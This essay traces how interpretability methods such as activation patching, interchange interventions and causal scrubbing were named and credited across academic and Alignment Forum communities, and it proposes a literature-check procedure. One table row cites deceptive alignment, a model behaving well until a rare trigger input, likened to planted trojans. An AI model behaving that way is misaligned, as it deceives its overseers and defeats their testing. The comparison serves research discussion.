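| Date | Work | Name or description of the operation | Links on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Giulianelli and colleagues | Updating a hidden state with a probe's gradient | Vig and colleagues cite it |
| 2020 | Vig and colleagues | Setting a mediator to measure an indirect effect | They cite Pearl, and Robins and Greenland |
| 2020 | Geiger, Richardson and Potts | Interchange intervention | They had no formal theory yet |
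| 2021 | Geiger, Lu and colleagues | Interchange intervention | They build on Beckers and Halpern |
| 2022 | Meng and colleagues | Causal tracing | They cite Pearl, and share an author with Vig and colleagues |
| 2022 | Wang and colleagues | Activation patching, path patching | Redwood credits them as a strong inspiration |
| Before 8 November 2022 | Chan and colleagues (draft) | Resampling ablation | Related work on ablations, causal tracing and heuristic explanations |
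| 3 December 2022 | Redwood Research (post) | Resampling ablation | The same three subjects as the draft |

### Where the names came from

Most of the names describe what their inventors were trying to do. "Mediator" and "indirect effect" come from statistics, and Vig and colleagues kept them. An "interchange intervention" exchanges a value between two runs. "Causal tracing" is used to find the route by which a fact reaches the output. Redwood's researchers contrast "causal scrubbing" with causal tracing, explaining that their method "scrubs away" every causal relationship that should not matter under the hypothesis. The name "resampling ablation" groups the operation with zero ablation and mean ablation, where most Alignment Forum readers would have looked for it.

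The origin of the term "activation patching" is less clear. Vig and colleagues, the Stanford group, and Meng and colleagues all had other names for what they did. Among the works in the table, the 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues is the earliest to use the phrase, for what the Stanford group would call an interchange intervention. But people at Redwood were already using the verb. In the draft, Chan and colleagues write about patching activations without explaining the expression, and define resampling ablation as patching in an activation from a random other input. Wang and colleagues may therefore have put into print what people at Redwood were already saying.

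The name "activation patching" does not refer to causality or mediation, and a newcomer who searched for it in 2022 would not have found the phrase in the 2020 articles that introduced the operation to language models. "Causal tracing" at least suggests a link to causal inference, and Meng and colleagues, who used that term, cited Pearl in the same paper.

### The exchanges on the forum

The missing work came up in the comments under the causal scrubbing post, where a reader said the method looked very similar to recent work from the Stanford AI Lab and linked to it. One of Redwood's authors replied that it was "a pretty different algorithm", though it tried to solve a related problem.

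Another commenter, almost certainly Erik Jenner, was not satisfied. He was working on a third approach and later linked to the comparison by Jenner and colleagues, calling it "ours". In both methods, he wrote, the explanation is a graph mapped onto the network. It predicts what happens when researchers replace activations with those from other inputs, and they check the prediction by making the replacements. He could find four differences: the type of output, the measure of partial success, the changes the Stanford group also made to the explanation, and the number of interventions in one run.

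He considered these different implementations of fundamentally the same idea, and asked what the author thought the important differences were. He accepted that the Stanford group had a somewhat different motivation, since they wanted to use the measure of an explanation's quality for other purposes.

In January 2023, Geiger's group released a paper that was evidently the first version of the long article by Geiger and colleagues (2025). Another participant read it and reported that only one of the four differences remained, the rule that the scrubbed output must stay the same. Jenner mostly agreed, although he thought the measures of success might still differ. He had previously described causal scrubbing as performing a subset of all interchange interventions, but now thought that treeification made it do some additional things. He still found it plausible that this would make little difference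 to which hypotheses pass, and was unsure how common or serious the disagreements between the methods were.

The author's reply was therefore a defensible description of the algorithm, but it did not justify leaving out the Stanford work. Redwood's post discusses causal tracing at length, although it describes causal tracing as addressing a different problem and working differently. By that standard, a method with a related aim and a nearly identical operation also belonged in the section. Nobody in this exchange mentioned the missing citation, and the author did not offer to add one.

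The second exchange followed a more general complaint. On 16 February 2023, Stephen Casper argued in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, published on the Alignment Forum, that safety researchers often reinvent or rename existing work. One of his examples was causal scrubbing. He called it an exciting approach to checking hypotheses, but thought it might not be very novel when researchers used it to find hypotheses by looking for parts of a network that they could scrub away. He considered that just a form of network compression. He did not mention Geiger in that passage.

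A reader made the connection in a comment. They did not work on interpretability, but had seen similar problems in research on how AI systems can learn human values. They quoted Stanford AI Lab's blog post and suggested that causal scrubbing might be another case of duplicated effort or rediscovery, but said they had not looked at it closely.

A causal scrubbing author replied to a reader that the team had been "quite familiar" with the work of Geiger and his colleagues before writing the post, and thought it "importantly different". They had apparently forgotten to cite it, and the author hoped a forthcoming paper would correct the omission.

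David Reber, who belonged to a causality research group at the University of Chicago, also commented on Casper's post. He thought much of the Alignment Forum had taken its idea of causality from Pearl's textbook and had missed most of the valuable work since then. He was talking about causality in general, and his description does not fit causal scrubbing, because according to the author's reply, Redwood's authors knew a recent line of work well.

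The reply's author had an interest in denying a rediscovery and wrote more than two months after the post, which weakens the reply as evidence. But the admission was unflattering, which makes it more credible, because omitting a closely related method is harder to excuse if you knew about it. The author spoke for the whole group, but this does not show that all eight authors had read the Stanford papers. The algorithm was still not a rediscovery if the people who designed it had read them.

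The correction promised for the paper does not seem to have come. In September 2025, the post's related work section still did not mention Geiger, whose work appeared only in the comments. Redwood Research also still asked readers to cite the 2022 Alignment Forum post, which suggests that no paper had replaced it. Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months after the post, which may explain why. Adding one sentence to the post would have been enough to correct the record.

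### Activation patching

The evidence clearly favours seeing activation patching as an adaptation under a new name, rather than an independent rediscovery or an uncredited borrowing. Vig and colleagues took the method from Pearl and credited him. Two years later, Meng and colleagues, who included one of the same authors, did the same.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts converged on the same operation as Vig and colleagues in the same year, without starting from mediation analysis. Both groups were academic, and neither of these first uses involved alignment researchers.

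Alignment researchers did contribute the name by which many people later learned the method. Someone who learned it as "activation patching" could easily have believed that it was new, or that it began with causal tracing. They would have been wrong, but their mistake does not make the original adaptation a rediscovery.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing is harder to classify, because a missing citation alone doesn't show what its authors had read. The reply under Casper's post is the only direct evidence. If the reply is accurate, they knew about a closely related method and did not cite it.

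Forgetfulness is a plausible explanation but not the only one. The authors believed that the Stanford method differed from theirs in important ways, which would have made it easier to forget. They also wrote for readers who knew the ablation studies from Anthropic and Redwood much better than papers on natural language inference. Nothing on record suggests they wanted to hide the resemblance, and one of them acknowledged the related aim as soon as a reader asked about it.

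Redwood is less likely to have adapted causal scrubbing from interchange interventions. Redwood says the ideas came from the work on indirect objects and from ARC's heuristic arguments. The details also fit a separate design. Redwood chose its own sampling scheme and its own measure of success, the average loss. The problem leaves both choices open, and a group that had started from the Stanford method would probably have kept at least one of Stanford's. Both methods use a graph for the hypothesis, a mapping onto the network and the swapping of activations. Anyone who wants to state a hypothesis about a network's internal steps and test it by intervention needs something like the first two, and two academic groups had already arrived at the third independently.

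The design therefore looks like convergence, though the researchers knew the earlier method when they published. These two judgements are compatible because the first concerns where the ideas came from and the second concerns what the researchers owed their readers. Neither fits the most natural sense of "rediscovery", which is an invention made in ignorance of the original.

The case of mediation analysis is less settled, since the author's reply concerned only Geiger's work. Redwood's authors had come across mediation analysis in some form, because they discuss in detail the paper by Meng and colleagues, which defines its measurements as indirect effects. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, one of the eight, also used the statisticians' term in the 2023 paper on path patching. But causal scrubbing does not divide an effect into direct and indirect parts, and its only debt to mediation analysis is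 the swapped activation. A citation would have helped readers place the method, but leaving it out matters much less than leaving out the Stanford papers, which tested the same kind of hypothesis in nearly the same way.

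## How the two literatures came to cite each other, 2023 to 2026

Redwood does not seem to have published its promised citation of the Stanford work, but others soon connected the two lines of research in print. Academics brought the alignment researchers' methods into their theory, and forum authors began to use the academics' terms.

### One theory paper, two titles

*Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, 2023) appeared as a preprint in January 2023, about a month after the causal scrubbing post, and became the long theory article that the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2025. It presented causal abstraction as a foundation for explainable AI, the broad field of explaining why models make the predictions they do. The preprint's abstract does not use the phrase "mechanistic interpretability".

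However, they were already reading the other community's work. They reviewed the circuits research by Olah and his colleagues, including Anthropic's work on induction heads, as well as the gender bias study and causal tracing. For interventions that use a value computed from another real input, they cited their own earlier papers alongside those of Vig and colleagues and Meng and colleagues. A reader could learn from that citation that interchange interventions, mediation analysis and causal tracing share an operation.

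In the abstract they named five methods as special cases of causal abstraction analysis, and causal scrubbing was not among them. It had been public for only a few weeks, so the omission says little about their willingness to cite it. A later version of the preprint has a new title and covers far more of the alignment researchers' methods:

| | January 2023 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
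| Title | *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* | *Causal Abstraction: A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability* |
| Authors | 3 | 11 |
| Field named in the abstract | Explainable AI | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Methods named in the abstract | LIME, causal effect estimation, causal mediation analysis, iterated nullspace projection, circuit-based explanations | Eleven, including causal scrubbing, causal tracing, mediation analysis, patching of activations and of paths, distributed alignment search, sparse autoencoders and activation steering |

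The later version still discusses LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input, in the body but no longer mentions it in the abstract. Methods added to the abstract include sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs.

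The order of the article's headings changed too. In January 2023, causal tracing came under "Causal Mediation Analysis". In the later version, mediation analysis is a subsection under activation patching, next to path patching, so the statisticians' method is presented as a special case of the newer term. This reverses the order in which the ideas arose, but it makes the article easier to find for newcomers, most of whom now meet the operation as activation patching.

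In the introduction to the later version, Geiger and colleagues cite eight works as examples of mechanistic interpretability, including the gender bias study by Vig and colleagues, the Stanford group's own 2020 paper, causal scrubbing, the work on indirect objects by Wang and colleagues, and the first of Olah's circuits articles. The term "mechanistic interpretability" was barely in use when the Vig and Stanford papers appeared in 2020, so Geiger and colleagues were applying the label retrospectively.

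The alignment side also influenced the theory. Geiger and colleagues list as their first contribution the extension of causal abstraction to features spread over overlapping sets of neurons. Their examples are features found by sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic and others had popularised in 2023, and by their own distributed alignment search. They trace the underlying idea to Smolensky's work of 1986 as well as to Olah's, so the alignment researchers made an existing problem urgent.

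The article gained a new title, more authors and a section on causal scrubbing during its 28 months at the journal. The abstract of the published version adds the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. So a reference to "Geiger et al. (2023)" may point to a version that doesn't mention sparse autoencoders or to one that discusses them at length, depending on which one the citing author used.

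### The forum catches up

On 8 June 2023, less than four months after a causal scrubbing author had admitted the missing citation, Jenner and colleagues published their comparison on the Alignment Forum. Redwood's related work section should have included such a comparison. They described the approach of Geiger's group alongside causal scrubbing, stated that resampling ablations and interchange interventions are exactly the same idea, and referred readers to Beckers and Halpern for the theory. They set up the problem as Redwood had and took their notation from Geiger's January preprint. Geiger and Lawrence Chan, the first author named on the causal scrubbing draft, gave them feedback.

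They wrote in their introduction that several lines of work had "mostly independently" developed similar answers to the question of what makes a mechanistic explanation correct. One of the three, Garriga-Alonso, had helped to develop causal scrubbing, so this is a second statement from inside the team that fits the view that the methods converged. Like the person who wrote the earlier reply, he had an interest in denying that Redwood had borrowed anything. But Geiger, the person most likely to object, had commented on the text, which gives the claim modest support, though commenting on a text does not mean endorsing it.

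Jenner thought causal abstraction was a promising way to unify the methods, but he wanted to keep other perspectives as well and did not see his own local test as particularly causal. The comments under the causal scrubbing post now link to the comparison, so readers can find the Stanford work from there, but not from the post itself.

Nanda's account of activation patching also changed over about a year. In his popular 2022 guide to the field, he credited the technique to Meng and colleagues. Saphra and Wiegreffe found it odd that he classed activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but not their paper, which uses patching to decide where to edit a model. In a March 2023 forum post, he called activation patching an innovation of mechanistic interpretability. In their paper on best practices later that year, he and Zhang listed causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal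 mediation analysis as other names for it.

That list gives a newcomer who starts from Zhang and Nanda's paper the terms to search for. It is less clear why the attribution improved. Zhang may have known the older work better, or Zhang and Nanda may have taken more care because they expected conference reviewers to know it.

Geiger also went to the other community in person, and in December 2023 he gave a talk to an alignment audience.

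### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Whether Nanda's claim of March 2023 was wrong depends on what "mechanistic interpretability" means. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who both come from language processing, distinguish four uses:

1. In the narrow technical sense, it is research that explains a network's behaviour by causal mechanisms among its internal representations.
2. In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals, such as its activations or weights.
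3. In the narrow cultural sense, it is any research from the community that grew up around the term.
4. In the broad cultural sense, it is all research on the interpretability of AI, and of language models in particular.

The same piece of work can count under one sense and not under another:

| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias study by Vig and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
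| Causal scrubbing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A probe of a model's activations, without interventions, by a language-processing group | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A study by alignment researchers that explains a model only from its answers to prompts | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Nanda was right in the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic interpretability", which includes the experiments of 2020, but wrong in the narrow cultural sense, because academics outside the community had used the technique first. Readers of a forum post would probably have understood the term in the cultural sense, so his claim could mislead them about who did the work.

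According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, recent work by Geiger, Mueller and others uses an even narrower definition than the first, reserving the term for explanations that cover the complete causal path from a model's input to its output. The induction-head explanation would not qualify, because it covers how a model copies the token that followed last time, but not how it recognises that a text repeats itself or how it turns the result into a prediction. Most of the early work that made the term popular would not qualify either, and few researchers have adopted this definition.

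### Why the older community took up the word

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to the history of the term. Olah introduced it in 2020 for research on image models. The dominant way to interpret these models was saliency, which highlights the pixels that most affect a network's decision. Saliency methods were attracting growing suspicion, and he wanted to set his study of circuits apart from them. This was a new direction in computer vision. Most machine learning research concerned images then. At ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any Association for Computational Linguistics conference.

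In 2021 the circuits researchers switched to language models, where other researchers already studied attention heads and single neurons and had begun to intervene on both. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in language, mechanistic interpretability directly continued the goals and methods of this work, and that only the culture was different. The original contrast with saliency did not last, because attribution patching brought back gradients, which many saliency methods rely on.

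Alignment researchers and academics had little chance to notice each other. Alignment researchers shared results on forums and in chat groups, and some argued against formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Saphra and Wiegreffe say these researchers may have taken the academics' absence as a lack of interest, when many academics had never heard of the forums. Their account, in which missing citations are usually due to ignorance, does not fit causal scrubbing, whose authors say they knew the Stanford work.

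Friction arose when the newcomers began submitting to academic conferences, and several language-processing researchers complained on social media in 2023 and 2024. Yonatan Belinkov, who worked on both the gender bias study and causal tracing, wrote that one paper failed to engage with about five years of earlier research. Others complained of reinvention and rediscovery, or said that particular results had already been published. Of the complaints Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, those with a clear subject concern probing, the geometry of representations and word co-occurrence statistics. They are good evidence of a general habit of overlooking earlier work and of resentment about it. For patching, the article's evidence is the attribution in Nanda's guide, which Saphra and Wiegreffe correct in a footnote by crediting Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues with the first use on neural networks.

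The academics nevertheless began to call their own research mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this mostly to incentives. Prospective doctoral students were especially excited about the topic, and supervisors need students. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that funds work on risks from advanced AI, had given millions of dollars in grants for it. The community linked to AI alignment also accounted for much of the growth in interpretability research, so academics who used the term showed that they wanted to take part in its discussions.

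Both authors belong to the community that felt overlooked and say little about its own failures to cite, so their account is probably somewhat one-sided. They do acknowledge that the newcomers made the field popular. The wider use of the word also helped the older papers, because once the gender bias study counted as mechanistic interpretability, a review of the field had to include it.

### Workshops, surveys and shared papers

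People from both groups were soon organising events together. In 2023 the BlackboxNLP workshop invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to a panel on what the term meant. Lawrence Chan, Geiger and Nanda were among the organisers of a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML 2024. Chan was an author of causal scrubbing, and he and his co-authors had forgotten to cite Geiger's work.

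There was less exchange in publishing. Mechanistic interpretability researchers began to send more papers to general machine learning conferences but, as Nanda conceded during the BlackboxNLP panel, not to the language-processing venues where the most closely related work appeared. One obstacle was the Association for Computational Linguistics' preprint policy, which it has since changed. Different conferences have different reviewers, and a reviewer who has never attended BlackboxNLP is less likely to notice that a result appeared there five years earlier.

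In 2024 Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues applied the statisticians' vocabulary of mediation to interpretability research. Their survey, later published in *Computational Linguistics*, sorts this research by the kind of mediator it studies, whether neurons, heads or directions. The scheme covers both circuits work from Anthropic and probing work from universities, since each has to choose which parts of a network to treat as intermediate variables.

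The clearest sign of a joint field is the author list of Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The 29 authors come from universities, companies and alignment organisations, and many of them took part in the events described so far:

| Author | Earlier part in this history |
|---|---|
| Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Adrià Garriga-Alonso | Authors of causal scrubbing |
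| Arthur Conmy | Worked on the indirect object circuit that inspired causal scrubbing |
| Atticus Geiger | Developed interchange interventions |
| David Bau | Co-author of the causal tracing paper |
| Stephen Casper | Complained in 2023 that safety researchers reinvent existing work |
| Neel Nanda | Proposed attribution patching and popularised activation patching |
| Tom McGrath | Described the Hydra effect in Pearl's notation |

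*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* appeared as a preprint in January 2025 and, by September, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal with public peer review, which the community's forum posts had lacked. Its 29 authors may not all agree with every attribution in the text, and some probably contributed little. But Geiger could correct statements about causal abstraction before publication, and former Redwood researchers could do the same for causal scrubbing.

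The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), published the same year by Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe and colleagues, scores methods from both traditions. Some, such as attribution patching, find the components and connections that matter for a task. Others, such as distributed alignment search, find where a hidden vector stores a particular high-level variable. Researchers who develop a method in one tradition can now compare it with the other's methods, which gives them a practical reason to read the other tradition's papers.

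In August 2025 Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire invited academic and industry researchers to a meeting about the next five years of interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), a contribution to that meeting, defends the field against critics who dismiss it. Potts, who co-wrote the January 2023 preprint, refers to "all of us in the field" and treats scepticism from outside as their common problem, although he had good reason to think of interpretability as two camps.

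### How even the credit is now

Recent technical papers freely mix the two vocabularies. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* explains the Stanford group's distributed alignment search in terms of activation patching, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* explains activation patching in terms of mediation analysis. But such papers come from theorists, who are the most likely to know the history. Saphra and Wiegreffe observed in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability research rarely referred to causality.

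Introductory material lagged behind. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular guides and tutorials often began their review of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, which leaves out the two academic groups who introduced the operation to language models in 2020. Newcomers learn the field's history from such guides, and many will never read the related work section of a theory paper, so a wrong starting date in a guide does more damage than one missing reference.

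A 2026 LessWrong discussion suggests that the history is at least reaching the forum. One participant warned newcomers that "mech interp" used to mean reverse-engineering a network's mechanisms but now covers any technique for examining a model's internals, so modern readers may misunderstand the claims in "ancient texts", meaning those from before 2024. Another wished that everyone entering the field would read the article by Saphra and Wiegreffe. This is one recommendation in one thread, but it pointed forum readers to an academic account that credits the work of 2020.

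The two groups of neural network researchers now credit each other fairly evenly in papers that compare or unify their methods. The academics cite causal scrubbing, and forum authors cite interchange interventions. The main exception is still the original causal scrubbing post.

Statisticians are cited less often. The survey by Mueller and colleagues cites them, as do the papers that adapted mediation analysis directly, but older results are less likely to reach people who patch activations. For example, the distinction between pure and total indirect effects was 34 years old when Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied it to noising and denoising.

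Citation counts would not show how evenly the two literatures credit each other. Most citation indexes do not cover forum posts, so they undercount causal scrubbing, and they either merge the different versions of the theory article into one entry or split them into two. A citation also does not show what its author took from the cited work. A paper may cite Pearl for the definition of an indirect effect and still report a noising result as the contribution of one component by itself, a mistake the older literature could have prevented.

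## What parallel work costs, and how to review literature before posting

In February 2023, Stephen Casper complained that safety researchers reinvent and rename existing work. He was worried mostly about wasted effort and confusion, and only partly about credit. Several readers disagreed with him. Causal scrubbing is a useful case for judging the dispute because its developers and readers publicly discussed its resemblance to the Stanford method.

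### Casper's argument

Casper was writing about people who study interpretability to make AI safer. They work in a few places, know each other personally and talk on the Alignment Forum. He had often heard them tell junior researchers to start projects and not spend much time on the literature. He agreed that nothing replaces experience on projects, but thought this advice left the community with blind spots. He had also heard people divide the field into mechanistic interpretability and, rather dismissively, "traditional interpretability".

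To show how much research lay outside the safety community, he pointed to a 2022 survey he co-wrote, which covers more than 300 works on the internals of neural networks. Only one of its 21 subsections was about circuits, and the safety community had done a significant part of the work in only four. These figures depend on how the survey divides the subject, so they are a rough guide at best.

His main examples of older work under new names were:

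| What safety researchers study | Older counterpart | What Casper thought they share |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemanticity and superposition, e.g. one neuron that responds to both cats and cars | Entanglement | The same problem under two names |
| Working out which algorithm a network uses | Writing programs automatically, or translating them between programming languages | Much the same task, which is known to be very hard |
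| Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well until a rare input triggers bad behaviour | Trojans, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model | An almost identical technical problem |
| Contrast-consistent search, which looks for signs of dishonesty in a model's activations | Probing without human labels | The same kind of method, though its inventors did not discuss the probing literature |

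Casper gave the most detail on entanglement, a term he traced to 2012 in deep learning. He believed that Olah and colleagues knew this literature when they wrote about polysemantic neurons in 2020, but they barely discussed it. Two groups then worked on the same problem using different terms. In 2022 Anthropic published the softmax linear unit, which makes neurons in the same layer compete so that fewer of them respond to several unrelated things. Other researchers had already used such competition, called lateral inhibition, to reduce entanglement. Casper thought Anthropic's article made the technique look newer than it was.

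Older work can also contain warnings, and Casper found one for users of causal scrubbing in the literature on network compression. In 2020 Ramanujan and colleagues took networks with random weights and removed the connections that hurt performance on a task. The remaining subnetwork could do the task even though its weights were never trained. A subnetwork that does a task in isolation may therefore do something else inside the full network, and a researcher who knew the compression literature would be more likely to check.

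In a May 2023 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, Casper divided mechanistic interpretability into coming up with a hypothesis about a network's algorithm and testing that hypothesis. He considered testing more tractable and gave causal scrubbing as an example of progress on it. He thought coming up with hypotheses was about as hard as writing programs automatically, and that researchers had avoided this difficulty by choosing tasks with simple answers. If he is right, two groups spent their effort on similar solutions to the easier half of the problem.

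### The replies

One reader objected to the words "reinventing" and "renaming". They thought mechanistic interpretability might require automatic programming, but that this was far from obvious. In their view, Casper could at most advise researchers to pay more attention to that field. They added that solving toy problems has often led to theories that help with real ones. Casper replied that basic insights can be useful in unexpected ways, but that he saw no clear trend towards competitive engineering tools after six years of circuits research. He did not defend his choice of words. The reader was right about this example, because two tasks can be equally hard for the same reasons without people who work on one having reinvented the other.

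Another reader thought it normal for groups to work on the same idea under different names. The names can reflect different interpretations, and the groups can learn from each other's perspectives. The reader said that, with hindsight, anyone can find an earlier version of almost any published idea, but two groups rarely do exactly the same technical work. It would be a problem if a group was isolated and its private vocabulary caused confusion or waste. To show that this had happened, Casper would have to name a result wrongly claimed as new or an avoidable confusion.

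Casper answered that the different terms had confused and limited him. On his forum page (as scasper), he says the work on superposition created harmful confusion and insularity. He also thought that the entanglement literature had produced useful methods for making networks easier to interpret, while the safety community had not. He objected to the missing citations in Olah's articles, and he also believed the articles had started a line of redundant research. His answer is partly the evidence the reader asked for, but one person's confusion does not show how common the problem was.

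A third reader defended reinvention, arguing that people do not see every consequence of what they know, so a new way of putting an old idea can save them a lot of thinking. Someone who works out a result alone also learns how to find such results, which they might not learn by reading the answer. The reader linked to an essay whose examples include potential energy, which began as a mathematical device for shortening calculations about gravity and later became central to physics. Casper accepted that reframing can be productive but denied that it reliably is. The essay did not make him glad that the groups he had criticised were working in isolation.

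A commenter on the essay argued that people who rediscover an idea usually believe in good faith that it is new, so it is unfair to accuse them of pretending. The commenter thought it was still worth telling them about the older version, because it may deepen their understanding of the new one and other people may already know it. This view is compatible with both positions.

Filan also questioned Casper's example, saying that one of the original papers on polysemanticity discusses disentanglement and that the article on softmax linear units mentions lateral inhibition. Casper replied that the researchers were probably aware of the older work. He was concerned about which ideas circulate in the community, where people might think of a technique in isolation and overlook alternatives from elsewhere. This claim is weaker than saying that the techniques were reinvented, and easier to defend.

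In the same interview he gave an argument for the other side. Alan Turing's machines and Alonzo Church's lambda calculus are equivalent definitions of what can be computed, and studying both arguably taught researchers more than either would have alone. But Turing learned of Church's work before his own article was published and added an appendix to show the equivalence, so readers had both approaches from the start and knew how they were connected.

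### What the parallel work cost in this case

Little of Redwood's effort on causal scrubbing seems to have been wasted. Replacing an activation with one from another input takes only a few lines of code, so most of the work presumably went into the sampling algorithm and the experiments on parentheses and induction, neither of which the Stanford group had done. In his later review of the post, Shlegeris asked whether the team had needed to invent "this whole recursive algorithm". He thought it had, because the method's main contribution is one number for a whole explanation, and he saw no way to get that number without applying all the interventions together.

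His answer compares causal scrubbing with simpler methods, not with an extended version of the Stanford method. The Stanford group was also moving towards several interventions in one run, which its January 2023 preprint allowed. A joint project might have reached a similar score sooner, but the preprint came out a month after Redwood's post, so Redwood could not have built on it.

Readers probably lost more. Chan and colleagues wrote in the introduction to their early draft that "there hasn't been much work" on how well an interpretation explains a model's behaviour. In the published post, they complained instead that researchers generally relied on ad hoc methods. A newcomer could conclude from either version that no general test existed, but Geiger, Lu and colleagues had already published one. The draft's claim is easier to defend if "mechanistic interpretability" means the work of one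 community, but most newcomers would not have known to read the term that way.

The Stanford group had also gone beyond testing networks for causal structure to training them to have it. Stanford AI Lab's blog post explains that researchers may fail to find the causal structure in a network if they test the wrong hypotheses. One response is interchange intervention training, which uses the swaps as a training signal. With the three-digit adding network, for example, a researcher copies the unit for $x + y$ from a run on (4, 5, 9) into a run on (1, 2, 3), and adjusts the weights until the network answers 12. After enough of these swaps, that unit should behave like $x + y$, so researchers don't have to search for it. Casper thought the safety community did too little work on making networks easier to interpret in the first place. A citation in the causal scrubbing post would have led readers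 to an example of such work.

The two vocabularies also wasted people's time. Jenner's question about how causal scrubbing differed from the Stanford work got no full answer until Jenner and colleagues published their comparison, six months after the post. This is a well-documented, though modest, example of the avoidable confusion that Casper's critic had asked for. A more serious example is that researchers who patched activations went without the distinction from statistics between pure and total indirect effects until 2026.

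### What a second group contributed

In the majority-vote example, causal scrubbing rejects the false hypothesis, which the early Stanford experiments would have accepted because they intervened on only one variable at a time. A group that had adopted the Stanford procedure might not have noticed this weakness as soon. The evidence for this is limited, because the Stanford group soon allowed several interventions at once without any visible prompting from Redwood, and nobody has shown that the weakness led anyone to accept a false explanation in actual research.

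Outsiders also examined causal scrubbing quickly, publishing *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* on 27 March 2023, less than four months after the post. Fast publication gives other people more time to find mistakes, and Redwood's researchers joined the discussion of those mistakes.

Redwood could have designed its own algorithm, posted it in December 2022 and cited the Stanford papers in the same post, and most of these benefits would have remained. The majority-vote example appears in a comparison of the two approaches, so people had to connect them before they could learn from the difference. The value of reframing is therefore a good reason to have developed causal scrubbing, but it doesn't justify leaving out the nearest earlier method.

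### Why more reading would not have fixed the omission

Casper's advice to engage more with outside work helps people who don't know about it. The causal scrubbing team, by its own account, already knew the Stanford work, so what it lacked was a check of the draft against what its members had read. Different failures need different remedies:

| What goes wrong | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
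| The authors do not know the earlier work | A newcomer who believes that activation patching began with causal tracing | A search for the operation under other names |
| The authors know the earlier work but leave it out | Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions | A check of the draft against a list of what the team has read |
| The authors cite the earlier work but readers overlook it | Pearl's definitions in the paper on causal tracing | The older term in the abstract or next to the new one |

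Outsiders find it hard to tell the first two failures apart. Another dispute under Casper's post concerned finite factored sets, Scott Garrabrant's framework for reasoning about causes. A critic doubted that its developers knew the academic literature on learning causal variables from data, because the critic had not seen it mentioned in their posts. Another participant replied that Garrabrant knew Pearl's work and built on it explicitly, but the objection concerned more recent work. A few sentences on that work in the posts would have settled the question.

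More reviewers might not have helped either. Redwood's post has eight authors, who thank eight people by name, and "many others", for feedback, but none of the eight named was one of the main Stanford researchers. Even Casper, one of the eight, who knew the interpretability literature unusually well, did not mention interchange interventions in his own criticism two months later. People who comment on a draft usually respond to what is in it, so authors have to ask directly about what is missing.

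### A procedure for the literature check

A check for forum posts should be short enough that people will do it. It works best if the team has kept a list of everything its members read during the project, including papers they rejected as too different. The steps are:

1. Describe the operation in two or three sentences without its new name or any other term that your group coined. A statistician should be able to understand the description.
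2. Write down the quantity that the method estimates, as a formula if possible. Two fields can use the same formula and have no technical terms in common.
3. Search for that quantity in each field that might have needed it earlier. For work on the internals of language models, these are at least statistics, causality and language processing. Use the words of each field.
4. Follow the references of the closest works in both directions, to the works they cite and to the works that cite them.
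5. Send the description to an author of the closest work, and ask what is wrong and what is missing.
6. State the differences in the post, precisely enough for readers to check them.
7. If readers point out a missing work or a wrong comparison, change the post itself and add the date. An answer in the comments is not enough, because many readers never get that far.

The first two steps matter most for a method with a new name, because a search for that name mainly returns the authors' own work.

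### The procedure applied to causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing can be described without its name. To test a claim that part of a neural network represents a certain feature of the input, a researcher replaces that part's activation with its activation on another input that has the same feature, and checks whether the network performs as well as before. Parts that supposedly don't matter get activations from any input.

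For a single part $M$ and a feature $\phi$, the quantity is

$$E_x\big[\,Y(x, M(x'))\,\big], \quad \text{where } x' \text{ is a random input with } \phi(x') = \phi(x)$$

and $Y$ measures performance. The researcher compares this with the ordinary average, $E_x[Y(x, M(x))]$. The full algorithm nests such draws, but one draw is enough for a search.

The formula looks like an indirect effect but is a different quantity. In the earlier example, $y = x + m + 2xm$, where $m$ copies $x$ and $x$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so $y$ is either 0 or 4 and averages 2. If $m$ comes from a random input instead, all four combinations of $x$ and $m$ are equally likely, and the values of $y$ are 0, 1, 1 and 4, which average 1.5. Resampling therefore changes the average by −0.5, whereas the natural indirect effect of changing $x$ from 0 to 1 is 1. The −0.5 comes entirely from the term $2xm$, since resampling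 doesn't affect the average of $x$ or $m$. A search only for "indirect effect" would find a related quantity, but not this one.

Redwood's resampling is closely related to the "interventional" effects that statisticians used in the leukaemia study, which also rely on random draws from similar cases. Epidemiologists use the random draw when they cannot estimate natural effects, whereas Redwood uses it to remove information. Still, Redwood's researchers wanted to know which correlations to preserve while resampling, which gave them a reason to read that literature.

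In the vocabulary of each field, the description might become:

| Field | The search in its own words | Earlier work that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Effect of drawing a mediator's value at random from similar cases | Interventional direct and indirect effects |
| Causality | When a simple causal model agrees with a detailed one under interventions | Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), Beckers and Halpern (2018) |
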